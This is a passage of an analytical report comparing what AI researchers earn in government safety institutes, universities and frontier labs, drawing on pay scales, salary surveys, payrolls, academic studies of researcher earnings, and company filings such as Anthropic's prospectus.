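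NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), a job-board listing from 3 February, gives a pay range of $121,785 to $197,200. The range was the same that month for two other NIST posts, *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), which was for work on security weaknesses in AI systems, and *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, which was for evaluating the most advanced models. NIST's *AI Standards Architect*, a job writing guidelines and standards, had a lower and wider range of $85,447 to $187,093.

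The job board that carried these listings also labelled the three research posts "GS-12" and showed a base range of $74,441 to $96,770. That label is misleading because GS-12 is the level of experience an applicant needs to enter band IV, which pays more. The advertised range already includes the federal pay supplement for location mentioned in the same listings, so adding the supplement would count it twice.

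### Locality pay and the ceiling

Federal employees get a percentage supplement to their basic pay that depends on where they work, and NIST publishes a separate chart for each pay area. The supplement is 33.94% in the Washington area (*2026 DCB pay chart*, 2026), 46.34% in the San Francisco Bay Area (*2026 SF pay chart*, 2026), and 17.06% in places without their own rate (*2026 RUS pay chart*, 2026).

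Dividing the $121,785 minimum by 1.3394 gives a basic rate of $90,925. The same calculation for the top of the standards architect's range gives $139,684. Applying each area's percentage to those two rates shows how much location matters:

| Pay area, 2026 | Locality supplement | Pay on a basic rate of $90,925 | Pay on a basic rate of $139,684 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rest of the US | 17.06% | $106,437 | $163,514 |
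| Washington | 33.94% | $121,785 | $187,093 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 46.34% | $133,060 | $197,200 (ceiling) |

Without a limit, the last amount would be about $204,400. Federal law limits basic pay plus locality pay to the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees, which is $197,200 in 2026. The limit is the same nationwide, so a senior researcher who had reached it in Washington would get no raise for moving to San Francisco, where many of the frontier labs are.

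The ceiling also narrows pay differences at the top of the scale. The lowest salary in the CAISI advertisements is 43% above the lowest in the standards architect's advertisement, but the highest is only 5% above. The ordinary scale cannot go above the ceiling, even for researchers with scarce skills. Agencies can pay recruitment and retention bonuses on top of salary, but the advertised ranges do not include them.

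US pay scales have risen slightly, while AISI's totals have not changed. A Federal Register (2026) notice records a 1.0% increase from January 2026, with locality percentages unchanged from 2025. The $121,785 minimum would therefore have been about $120,600 in 2025.

### Faster hiring on limited terms

NIST advertised the CAISI research post under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip some of the normal federal hiring steps. NIST does not have to rate and rank applicants, and the usual preference for military veterans does not apply. This makes hiring quicker but does not change the pay ceiling.

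The job is less secure than people tend to expect of government work. NIST can extend the appointment up to four years without a new competition. It may also require a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest. A second NIST vacancy notice, for a CAISI specialist in offensive cyber operations, has the same terms and the same two pay bands. It also requires a current top-level security clearance, which shrinks the pool of applicants but does not raise the published pay scale.

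AISI has used short contracts too. In 2024, its senior research scientist post was a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months, and its software engineering post was a fixed-term job or secondment of 18 to 24 months. A pay scale doesn't show whether a £135,000 salary is for a temporary or a permanent post, though the two are different offers.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It uses the same salary scales as other EU institutions, set by the EU Staff Regulations and the related rules for non-permanent staff. The regulations include no equivalent of AISI's technical talent allowance.

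The two main types of contract for specialists are temporary agent and contract agent. Temporary agents in policy and scientific jobs have grades from AD (administrator) 5 upwards. Contract agents doing comparable work are in function group IV, which covers grades 13 to 18 and has starting pay well below AD 5. The Commission has recruited technology specialists for the AI Office as contract agents. Each grade has several steps, and a recruit's experience affects where they start.

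The EU quotes basic salaries by the month. AD 5 starts at roughly €6,000 a month, or €72,000 over a year, before allowances and deductions. Someone who moves to Brussels from another country can usually also get an expatriation allowance of 16%. With no family allowances, the calculation is:

**€6,000 + (16% × €6,000) = €6,960 a month, or €83,520 a year**

A Belgian colleague in the same job and grade who already lived in Brussels would normally get only the €6,000. Staff with a spouse or children can receive household, child and education allowances, and the 16% applies to the household and child allowances as well as to salary. Two researchers on the same grade and step can therefore have quite different monthly pay because of their nationality, previous residence or family.

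EU staff pay tax on these salaries to the EU, at rates that rise in steps from 8% to 45%, and are exempt from national income tax. They also contribute to an EU pension and health insurance. Comparing their gross pay with gross pay elsewhere can therefore be misleading. Suppose two people each earn €80,000, and one loses 20% in tax while the other loses 40%. The first keeps €64,000, a third more than the second, who keeps €48,000.

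### People the scales do not cover

AISI's pay scale does not cover researchers on loan who keep their usual salary, so they could earn above or below its bands. In its 2024 advertisement for a senior research scientist, AISI suggested secondment from a current employer or a third party for applicants who did not meet the nationality rules.

CAISI has similar arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported that the centre planned to bring in experts as guest researchers and through collaborations with nonprofits, as well as hiring federal staff. A researcher who came through a nonprofit might be paid by that organisation, and any public record of their pay would then be on its Form 990.

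NIST also runs the Professional Research Experience Program, which gives universities awards to supply researchers for joint projects. NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)*, a post on technical standards, offers $60,000 to $120,000. That maximum is below the minimum for CAISI's February research posts. Two people working on related problems at the same agency could be paid under different systems, only one of which appears in the federal pay tables.

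### Evidence of pay received

Even for regular employees, average pay can't be calculated from a pay scale without knowing how many people are on each level. AISI had a technical team of about 100 people in August 2025. In a hypothetical team of 100 with 20 people on each level, all paid at the middle of their band, mean cash pay would be £109,000. If the same team instead had 30 people on Level 3, 40 on Level 4, 20 on Level 5, eight on Level 6 and two on Level 7, the mean would be £92,300.

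Other UK disclosures only partly fill this gap. Government departments publish senior officials' pay in £5,000 bands and list junior posts by grade, with the salary range and number of posts. Most AISI researchers have base salaries below the senior grades, so their pay is unlikely to be disclosed individually. If the grade tables showed only base pay, they would understate a Level 4 researcher's total pay by about half. A department's annual report gives its top officials' pay and the median for its workforce, but one institute's researchers would barely affect that median.

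AISI will also soon be harder to track in these documents. The UK government is breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to its July 2026 fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Anyone following AISI in the staffing data will have to switch departments partway through the series, and a change in the department's totals could reflect the reorganisation more than any change in pay.

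The US comes closest to showing what individual government researchers earn. Federal rules make most civil servants' job titles, grades and salary rates public, and the Office of Personnel Management publishes workforce statistics by agency and occupation. Those statistics can show how salaries at NIST are distributed across the pay bands, not only each band's minimum and maximum. However, they can't isolate CAISI, which shares its agency and occupational series with other NIST teams. The research scientist post, for example, is in series 2210, for information technology specialists, so a search for that code at NIST would also find the people who run the agency's computers. Isolating CAISI would require matching a list of its staff to individual salary records, and the result would still omit guest researchers and anyone else paid by another employer.

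## University salary surveys and public payrolls

Surveys of US university pay cover hundreds of thousands of people and record actual salaries, whereas a government pay scale gives only a range for each grade. But the surveys group people by rank or department, never by research topic, so they average the pay of a professor who studies how to control AI systems with that of one who designs databases. Most also report pay for a nine-month teaching year and leave out what professors earn elsewhere.

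### The Taulbee Survey of computing departments

The most detailed source on computer scientists is the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association has run every year since 1974. It covers US and Canadian departments that award PhDs in computing. The *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that 141 of the 226 departments and schools contacted answered the main questionnaire. The response rate rose from 50% in 2024 to 62%, but only because the association contacted fewer departments. The number of responses fell from 157 to 141.

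The survey's response rate was 68% among US computer science departments and 13% among computer engineering departments. About three-quarters of all respondents were at public universities. The association cautions that larger departments and those that do more research may respond more consistently. Research-intensive universities also pay more, so the results could somewhat overstate pay in computing departments as a whole. They may better reflect pay in academic AI safety, since safety groups tend to be at large research universities such as Berkeley.

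The salary figures below come from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. They are nine-month salaries at US universities, in effect on 10 July 2025. The public and private columns cover computer science departments only.

| Rank | People | Median ($) | 90th percentile ($) | Public median ($) | Private median ($) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant professor | 1,551 | 131,032 | 156,271 | 129,374 | 146,583 |
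| Associate professor | 1,290 | 149,014 | 183,724 | 144,765 | 166,415 |
| Full professor | 1,966 | 203,943 | 272,983 | 201,235 | 229,827 |
| Researcher | 233 | 126,250 | 200,765 | 122,013 | 161,570 |
| Postdoc | 376 | 66,504 | 79,466 | 65,312 | 76,000 |

The association calculates the mean salary for each academic rank in each department, then reports the median and percentiles of those means. A department with nine full professors earning $200,000 and one earning $600,000 would count as $240,000, and the $600,000 salary would not appear in the results. The 90th percentile for full professors, about $273,000, is therefore a high departmental average, and some individuals earn far more.

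The "researcher" row is probably the closest match to a research scientist in a university safety group. It covers people with PhDs who spend most of their time on research, usually on fixed-term contracts and often with grant funding. But only 39 departments reported any, and their average salaries ranged from about $69,000 at the 10th percentile to $201,000 at the 90th. The 25 researchers hired in 2025 had a median salary of $82,612.

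New assistant professors had a median salary of $128,000, only about $3,000 less than assistant professors as a whole. The $128,000 median is the best single figure for what a university offers someone starting on the tenure track in computing.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Salary Survey (2025)* instructs departments to leave out summer support and extra pay for administrative duties. Departments are also told to omit anyone on a negotiated reduction in hours, so a professor who has gone half-time to work at a company should not appear. The questionnaire has no question about research area.

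### University pay in all fields

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) runs a much larger survey. *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026) covers 359,234 full-time faculty at 768 institutions, from community colleges to doctoral universities. Their average salary was $119,836, but that figure has little to do with AI research because it includes every subject and many colleges that do hardly any research.

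At doctoral universities, assistant professors averaged $105,052, associate professors $122,300 and full professors $184,361 (AAUP, 2026). The Taulbee medians for computing faculty are 25%, 22% and 11% higher respectively. The comparison is rough because the Taulbee figures are medians of departmental averages and the AAUP figures are ordinary means, but computing professors do seem to earn a premium that shrinks with seniority. One possible reason is that competition for new PhDs raises starting salaries faster than universities raise existing professors' pay.

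Location affects pay about as much as subject does. Full professors at doctoral universities earned an average of $217,756 in the Pacific states, where many of the frontier labs are, and $145,970 in the group of southern states that includes Alabama and Tennessee.

The AAUP survey poorly covers the people a lab would most like to hire. Under the AAUP's *Explanation of Statistical Data* (2026), universities leave out postdocs, research professors without teaching duties, anyone on unpaid leave, and "extreme outliers", whose base salary is well outside the norm for their rank. An AI professor whose university matched a lab's offer could easily be one of these outliers.

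The *Annual Surveys* by CUPA-HR, an association of university human resources staff, fill part of this gap. The latest faculty survey includes 8,416 non-tenure-track research faculty, only 3% of its 280,128 full-time faculty.

The AAUP found that average university salaries rose 2.3% between fall 2024 and fall 2025 while prices rose 2.7%, and that real pay was still about 9.5% below its 2019 level. On top of salaries, employers spent an average of $13,281 on retirement and $15,034 on medical insurance for each faculty member with access to those benefits.

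### From nine months to a full year

A US professor's quoted salary usually covers the teaching year, about nine months. Many professors also work through the summer and charge that time to research grants, at a monthly rate of one-ninth of the salary:

**Yearly pay = nine-month salary × (1 + paid summer months ÷ 9)**

The National Science Foundation, a major funder of US computer science, normally allows senior researchers no more than two months' salary a year from its grants. Other funders and company gifts can sometimes cover the third month. Applied to the Taulbee medians, the formula gives:

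| Rank, 2025 | No summer pay ($) | Two months ($) | Three months ($) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant professor | 131,032 | 160,150 | 174,709 |
| Associate professor | 149,014 | 182,128 | 198,685 |
| Full professor | 203,943 | 249,264 | 271,924 |

A full professor's yearly pay differs by $68,000 depending on whether the nine-month or twelve-month column is used. Comparing the nine-month figure with a lab's base salary overstates the pay gap for professors with summer funding. Multiplying every salary by 12/9 can understate the gap, because it adds three months of summer pay that some professors may not have received.

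Some universities convert academic-year pay to annual pay using a ratio other than 12/9. UW–Madison (2024) set the minimum pay for a half-time research assistant in 2025–26 at $29,157 for the academic year or $35,636 for an annual appointment, a ratio of 11/9. Multiplying the academic-year figure by 12/9 would give $38,876, which is 9% too high.

Universities convert eleven- and twelve-month salaries to an academic-year basis before they report them to the AAUP survey, and each university chooses its own conversion factor. A twelve-month salary of $180,000 could enter the survey as $135,000 (9/12) or as $147,273 (9/11). A reader who scaled the second figure back up by 12/9 would get $196,364 instead of $180,000.

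### PhD stipends and postdoc pay

PhD students and postdocs do much of the safety research at universities, and they earn far less than professors. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* gives nine-month stipends for 2025–26 as medians of departmental averages. The median was $27,450 for research assistants, whom grants often pay for, and $34,000 for students on full fellowships. For research assistants, the median was $26,000 at public universities and roughly $38,000 to $39,000 at private ones. Departments report the stipend for first-year students and leave out free tuition.

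A research assistant paid $27,450 for nine months would earn $36,600 a year if the same monthly rate continued through the summer. That is very close to the median in *STEM*, an April 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. No central record existed of what universities pay students and postdocs from federal grants, so the GAO collected salary data from the universities that spend the most on research. Graduate researchers at 48 of them had a median salary of about $36,000 in academic year 2025. The National Science Foundation's fellowship paid $37,000.

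Postdoc pay is harder to determine. The Taulbee median of $66,504 is supposed to cover nine months, which would make it $88,672 over a full year. But the GAO found a yearly median of about $62,200 at 45 universities. Computing may pay postdocs better than other sciences, and the GAO's figure covers many biologists. Of the 22,262 science postdocs with federal funding in 2023, only 457 were in computer and information sciences.

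Still, a difference of more than $26,000 is suspicious. Postdocs normally work all year, so many departments most likely entered a twelve-month salary in the nine-month box. It seems safer to treat $66,504 as yearly pay. The "researcher" figure of $126,250 is uncertain for the same reason. It could be a full year's salary, or a nine-month salary equivalent to as much as $168,333 a year.

Postdocs earn much less than they could elsewhere with the same qualifications. According to the GAO, US workers with a doctorate had median earnings of about $118,500 in 2024, nearly twice its figure for postdocs.

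### Research posts in the UK

British employers quote academic salaries for the whole year, so the figures need no conversion. In August 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised several fixed-term research posts. It offered research associates, roughly the postdoc level, £45,505 to £51,465 and senior research associates £57,000 to £58,482. A research engineer on a twelve-month contract would get £45,505 to £51,241 to build AI agents that protect the computer systems behind energy and water supplies.

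All of these salaries are below £65,000, the lowest cash pay on AISI's technical scale, though the institute listed another fixed-term post, in fundamental research, at £82,500. Few of these jobs would count as AI safety research under this report's definition, but they show what a UK academic employer currently offers people with similar skills.

### Public payrolls

Many US states treat the pay of public university staff as public information. The University of California, which includes Berkeley, publishes each employee's job title and gross pay for the calendar year, split into regular pay, overtime and other pay. Unlike the survey figures, these are the amounts people received, so they include summer salary and payments for administrative work.

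If a professor had a nine-month salary of $200,000, two months of summer pay at the same monthly rate and $10,000 for running a research centre, the Taulbee Survey would count $200,000 and the public payroll would show $254,444, or 27% more. Neither figure would include the university's pension and insurance contributions.

As on Form 990, a payroll entry may cover only part of a year, for instance when a professor takes unpaid leave to work at a company. Excluding unusually low totals therefore makes the average for a rank more reliable, though it can also exclude people who work part-time.

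AI researchers are hard to identify in public payrolls. California's job titles distinguish professors on the business, economics and engineering pay scale from those on the general scale, but they don't distinguish computer science professors from accounting professors. An analyst would have to match a department's staff list to the payroll, then decide who works on safety. PhD students on fellowships may be missing from the payroll because a fellowship is not usually a wage.

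Private universities such as Stanford do not publish their payrolls. Their Form 990 tax filings are little help, because the few top earners listed at a large university are seldom computer scientists.

### Following AI scientists into industry

Salary surveys show what people earn while they stay in universities. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a direct comparison with industry. They obtained the earnings of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021 by matching people who had published academic papers to the wage records that US employers file for unemployment insurance, which the Census Bureau holds. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published more in AI or a related topic, such as computer vision or data science, than in any other field.

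The records show pay received, including shares that had vested and stock options that employees had exercised. They leave out options that employees still held and any later gains on shares. The gap turned out to depend heavily on which researchers are compared:

| Yearly earnings of US AI researchers, in 2015 dollars | Industry | Universities | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 10%, 2001 | 236,300 | 183,500 | 1.3 |
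| Top 10%, 2021 | 517,300 | 185,700 | 2.8 |
| Top 1%, 2001 | 595,000 | 301,000 | 2.0 |
| Top 1%, 2021 | 1,940,000 | 392,000 | 4.9 |

At the top 1%, the gap between industry and academic pay grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The pay levels behind these figures are close to the minimum needed to be in each top group, so average pay within each group would be higher. The calculation compares researchers at the same position in separate industry and academic rankings, without matching them by age or ability.

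The differences are smaller further down the pay scale. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, a ratio of 1.7, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000, a ratio of 1.5. These are geometric means, which give very high earners less weight than ordinary means do. The university averages include PhD students and part-time teachers, so the gap for established faculty could be narrower.

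In this study, "industry" means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks. A safety nonprofit such as METR would also count as industry. The data end in 2021, before the recent growth of the frontier labs. Evidence on those labs' pay comes from company accounts and visa records.

### How movers differ from stayers

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave academia for companies. Some of them would probably have been well paid wherever they worked, so a simple comparison of pay in the two sectors overstates how much working in industry raises pay.

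Akcigit and colleagues tried to deal with this by leaving out academics who stayed at the same university. They compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities, so everyone in the comparison had been willing to change jobs. They also measured each person's pay against their own earlier pay, which removes lasting differences between individuals, and dropped the year just before the move in case job-hunting had lowered earnings.

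Three years after moving, the earnings of those who went to industry had risen 63% relative to those who changed universities. Given the margin of error, the true figure is probably between about 54% and 73%. Among scientists in all fields, the equivalent gain was 23%.

The 63% figure is a better estimate of what moving to industry is worth than the $1.5 million gap, but it may still be too high. Two years before the move, the people who later went to industry were earning about 37% less, on average, than those who later changed universities. Many may have been PhD students or postdocs. For example, a 30-year-old postdoc who joins a company and a 30-year-old assistant professor who changes universities may match on age and field, but the postdoc could have expected a large raise from almost any permanent job.

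On those averages, a 63% relative gain from starting pay that was 37% lower would leave the two groups earning about the same three years later, so the large raise does not imply a large pay gap. This is only a rough calculation because the averages are not adjusted for age. The study also included only people who stayed in industry for several years after moving, which excludes anyone who soon went back.

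Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied the same problem using a conference's acceptance decisions. From the career histories of about 150,000 computer science researchers, they focused on some 18,000 who first submitted a paper to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referee scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

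The data track jobs, not pay, so they can't be used to calculate a pay gap. They show that companies recruit researchers soon after a visible success. Researchers who later joined the six companies had also been increasing their output faster than those who later took tenure-track jobs. Two researchers with the same publication record might therefore already have been heading for different salaries. The six companies include Google's parent, Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

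The shift away from universities was already large before the current boom. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of computer science PhD graduates working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47%, while the share at the six companies rose from 5% to 11%.

There is less evidence on what has happened since. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, wrote in September that friends and colleagues had left academic posts at prestigious institutions, including the authors' own universities, Stanford and the University of Texas. Their account supports the idea that academics are leaving, but because it covers only people the two of them know, it cannot show how many have left or for how much money. They also point out that lab staff can use models months ahead of the public ones, an attraction that a salary survey would not measure.

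The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey found that 90% of responding departments lost at least one faculty member in 2025. This figure alone is weak evidence that faculty are moving to the labs, because a department with 50 professors could expect to lose someone to retirement in most years.

### Second jobs and outside income

Academics can earn money from industry while keeping their university jobs, by consulting, holding shares in a start-up or splitting their week with a company. The Taulbee and AAUP surveys leave out all of this income, as do public payrolls, which show only what the university paid.

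Akcigit and colleagues' records include second jobs, so they show some of researchers' outside income. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of AI researchers whose main job was at a university also had a job outside higher education, up from 9.9% between 2001 and 2016. These jobs provided 7.6% of the whole group's earnings, up from 6.3%. If the people with second jobs had average university salaries, they earned roughly 70 cents outside for every dollar the university paid them.

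The real amount must be higher, because US companies report payments to independent consultants on a different tax form, which these records do not include. A professor who advised a lab as a contractor would appear to have no outside income, as would one with unsold start-up shares that had risen in value.

Researchers with joint posts can drop out of the academic figures entirely. The study assigns each researcher to whichever job pays more, so a professor who spends half the week at a lab and earns more there than at the university is counted as an industry researcher. The Taulbee Survey would leave out the same person because of their reduced hours, and a public payroll would show only their university pay. In each case, the data understate what the best-paid academics earn and make the pay gap between universities and companies look wider than it is for them.

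## Company accounts and visa records

University surveys and payrolls don't cover researchers once they go to work for a company full-time, but two other public sources do. Publicly traded companies publish accounts that include the cost of equity but combine all employees' pay. US employers that sponsor foreign workers file a wage for each job, but that wage excludes equity.

### What a prospectus discloses

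Before a company offers its shares to the US public, it has to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The prospectus shows what the company spends on staff, how much of that is stock-based compensation, how many people it employs and what it pays a few executives. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so it is more reliable than most other evidence on lab pay.

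Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company amended it several times before its shares began trading on 19 November. The first version lacked full results for July to September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this to timing, since the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier. An amendment on 2 November added the results and is the source of the press figures on Anthropic's pay in that quarter.

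Individuals appear only in the section on executives. SEC rules require a company of Anthropic's size to list its chief executive, chief financial officer and three other best-paid executive officers. Anthropic's chief executive received $18 million in 2025, mostly in equity, according to The News International (2026), and the company has since doubled the job's salary to $1.4 million. Anthropic pays its seven co-founders on a principle of parity, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026).

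These amounts don't help much in estimating researchers' pay. The executive table counts an equity grant in full in the year the company makes it, so a four-year grant worth $16 million would add $16 million to the first year's pay and nothing to the next three. The table also omits researchers who are not executive officers, even if they earn more than the chief executive.

### Checking the $106,920 figure

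The best-known number from the filing is an average. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the cost of employing one person at Anthropic at $106,920 a month. The calculation is:

**$1.7 billion ÷ 5,300 employees ÷ 3 months ≈ $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year**

Both inputs match other reports of the filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives a headcount of about 5,300 on 30 September and personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of the year. Adding $1.7 billion for the third quarter brings the nine-month total to $4.85 billion. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), relaying Business Insider, gives $4.8 billion for the nine months, or 15% of revenue. The $4.85 billion total is 14.6% of the $33.24 billion in revenue that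 Kabir gives for the same period.

The headcount is the less reliable input because it counts employees on the last day of the quarter, and the company was hiring very fast. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady rate after that, it grew by about 8.6% a month and had around 4,140 employees at the end of June 2026. Its average headcount over the third quarter would then be about 4,700, which would raise the yearly cost per employee to $1.45 million.

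IT之家 also reports a stock-based compensation expense of $1.1 billion, which leaves about $0.6 billion for wages, bonuses, benefits and the employer's payroll taxes.

| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Total for the quarter | Yearly rate per employee, 5,300 staff | Yearly rate per employee, 4,700 staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equity (accounting cost) | $1.1 billion | $830,000 | $936,000 |
| Wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes | $0.6 billion | $453,000 | $511,000 |
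| **Total** | **$1.7 billion** | **$1,283,000** | **$1,447,000** |

Almost two-thirds of the cost is therefore equity. The rest is higher than average base salary because it includes insurance, retirement contributions and taxes paid on top of salary. This remainder is also approximate. If the equity expense was really $1.05 billion or $1.15 billion, the second row for 5,300 staff would be about $491,000 or $415,000.

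### An average over the whole company

Anthropic's personnel expense covers recruiters, lawyers and sales staff as well as researchers. Technical staff at AI companies usually earn more than most of their colleagues, so the mean for researchers alone could well be above $1.28 million. The median could be far lower, because equity is very unevenly spread.

If 100 of the 5,300 employees had equity grants that cost $10 million each a year, they would account for $1 billion of the $4.4 billion yearly equity cost. The other 5,200 would average about $654,000, compared with $830,000 for the whole company. Many of them would be below $654,000, since that figure is also a mean.

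Length of service widens the differences, because people who joined early got their shares when the company was worth much less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months. That is plausible, because with steady growth of 8.6% a month and no departures, half the staff would have joined within the past eight and a half months.

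### How the accounts value equity

A US company records an ordinary share grant at its value on the day of the grant and spreads that cost over the period in which the employee earns the shares. Later changes in the share price do not alter the recorded cost.

Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, lists a funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. If a researcher had been hired then with equity worth $800,000 over four years, the accounts would show a cost of $200,000 a year for that equity. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, about eleven times the earlier valuation. At that price, one year's worth of the researcher's shares could have been worth up to about $2.2 million, though somewhat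 less in practice because Anthropic had since issued new shares to investors.

Even someone who received shares at the offer price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) set on 18 November, would have gained 34% when trading opened the next day. But most of these gains were still unrealised. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

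In February 2026, Anthropic launched an offer that let current and former staff sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra. That is more than the company's total personnel expense for the first nine months of the year. The accounting cost can therefore be very different from the money employees receive, and it is usually much smaller when a company's value is rising quickly.

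Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.04 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz explained that the $80 billion loss in the first half came from revaluing notes (debt that converts into shares) as the company's shares became more valuable, rather than from pay.

### Timing and one-off charges

A company can also record the cost of a grant unevenly. Take the $1.2 million grant from the invented lab offer, and assume that a quarter of it vests each year. Under the simplest method, the expense is $300,000 a year. Under the other common method, which companies have to use for some types of grant, each quarter of the grant counts as a separate award, with its cost spread from the grant date to its own vesting date. The first year then includes all of the first award, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth:

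**$300,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = $625,000**

The expense falls to $325,000 in the second year, $175,000 in the third and $75,000 in the fourth. At a company where most employees joined within the past year, this method would make average equity pay look much higher than the yearly value of the grants.

Many private companies also grant shares that vest only if the company lists on a stock exchange or another firm buys it. Under the accounting rules, the company records no expense for these shares until that happens, then records all at once the expense for the time employees have already worked. Anthropic's third quarter ended before its listing, so the $1.1 billion excludes any grants that still depended on a listing. If Anthropic had made such grants, its fourth-quarter expense will jump, and a per-employee figure based on that quarter would be far too high.

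The third-quarter cost per employee does not look inflated compared with the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had many fewer people and personnel expenses averaged $1.58 billion a quarter. Assuming the same steady growth in headcount, it had about 3,270 employees on average in the first half, at a yearly cost of $1.93 million each. That is a third more than the $1.45 million for the third quarter.

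The February share sale may be one reason the cost per person would have been higher in the first half than in the third quarter. When employees sell shares in such an offer for more than their accounting value, the company may have to record the difference as pay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic linked the rise in its personnel expenses since the first half of 2025, which included $1.9 billion in stock-based compensation and $510 million in cash, to its growing headcount. Headcount growth explains the higher total but not a higher cost per person. Hiring may also have been less steady than this calculation assumes.

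### Matching employees' donations

Anthropic has offered to match shares that its employees give to charity. In its job advertisements, it once promised three shares for every one donated, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. In later advertisements, it offered one share for every one donated, on up to a quarter of the grant.

Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the financial figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a non-cash expense for these donations. The expense probably has its own line in the accounts, since press descriptions of the $1.7 billion mention wages, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock-based compensation, but not donations. If so, the $1.28 million per employee excludes the matching.

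Leaving out the donation match makes sense when comparing pay. Under the later terms, a researcher with a $1.2 million grant could donate $300,000 of it, and Anthropic would give the charity another $300,000. The researcher would keep $900,000 with or without the match. Researchers who already planned to donate might value the offer highly, but others would gain nothing from it. Dividing the match expense by headcount could also mislead, because the expense may cover promises made over several years, mainly to early employees with valuable shares.

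### OpenAI's equity bill

The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025, which drew on figures the company had given investors. It put stock-based compensation for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. That implies a total of about $6 billion, not counting salaries and benefits.

Anthropic's equity cost per employee was $830,000 to $936,000 at a yearly rate in the third quarter of 2026, so OpenAI appears to have paid considerably more in shares. But the two figures cover different periods, and both depend on when each company made its grants and what its shares were worth that day. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2026 could easily have received more in shares than an OpenAI employee who joined in 2023. Both figures are also means for the whole company, which a few very large grants can raise.

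### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, divides its results into a few large segments, such as Google Services and Google Cloud, and does not report DeepMind's staff costs or headcount separately. In 2024 Alphabet recorded $22.8 billion in stock-based compensation for about 183,000 employees, or roughly $124,000 each. DeepMind's few thousand employees have little effect on that average, which also includes data centre technicians and advertising sales staff.

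Alphabet publishes its median employee's total compensation, which Anthropic's prospectus does not include. Large US public companies must disclose this figure so that shareholders can compare it with the chief executive's compensation. Alphabet's median was about $332,000 in 2024. Huge grants affect a median less than a mean, but the median is even less useful as a guide to pay at DeepMind. If everyone at DeepMind already earned more than the median, Alphabet could double their pay without changing the median.

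Anthropic will probably also have to publish its median pay. Smaller newly listed companies can claim an exemption as "emerging growth" companies, but Anthropic did not tick that box on the cover of its November amendment. The requirement starts with the first full financial year after a listing, so under the existing rules the first median would cover 2027 and appear in 2028. It would be the first official median for pay at a frontier lab, although it would still cover all staff.

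### Accounts of UK subsidiaries

Under British company law, a UK subsidiary of a group like Alphabet files its own accounts at Companies House, the public register. Unless the subsidiary is small, the accounts must state its average number of employees and its staff costs, divided into wages, social security and pensions. Staff costs should include the cost of any shares in a US parent that the subsidiary's employees receive.

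DeepMind's UK accounts once gave a fairly clear view of its pay. In 2017 the New York Times used them to calculate that DeepMind's staff costs in 2016 were $138 million, or $345,000 for each of its roughly 400 employees. At the time, most of DeepMind's staff worked in London for a single company, so the accounts covered nearly the whole lab.

That calculation would be harder to interpret now. In 2023, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Many Google Brain researchers worked in the US for Google itself, so the accounts of DeepMind's UK company leave out a large part of today's lab. The UK company's staff costs could also change because employees moved between Alphabet companies, even if nobody's pay changed.

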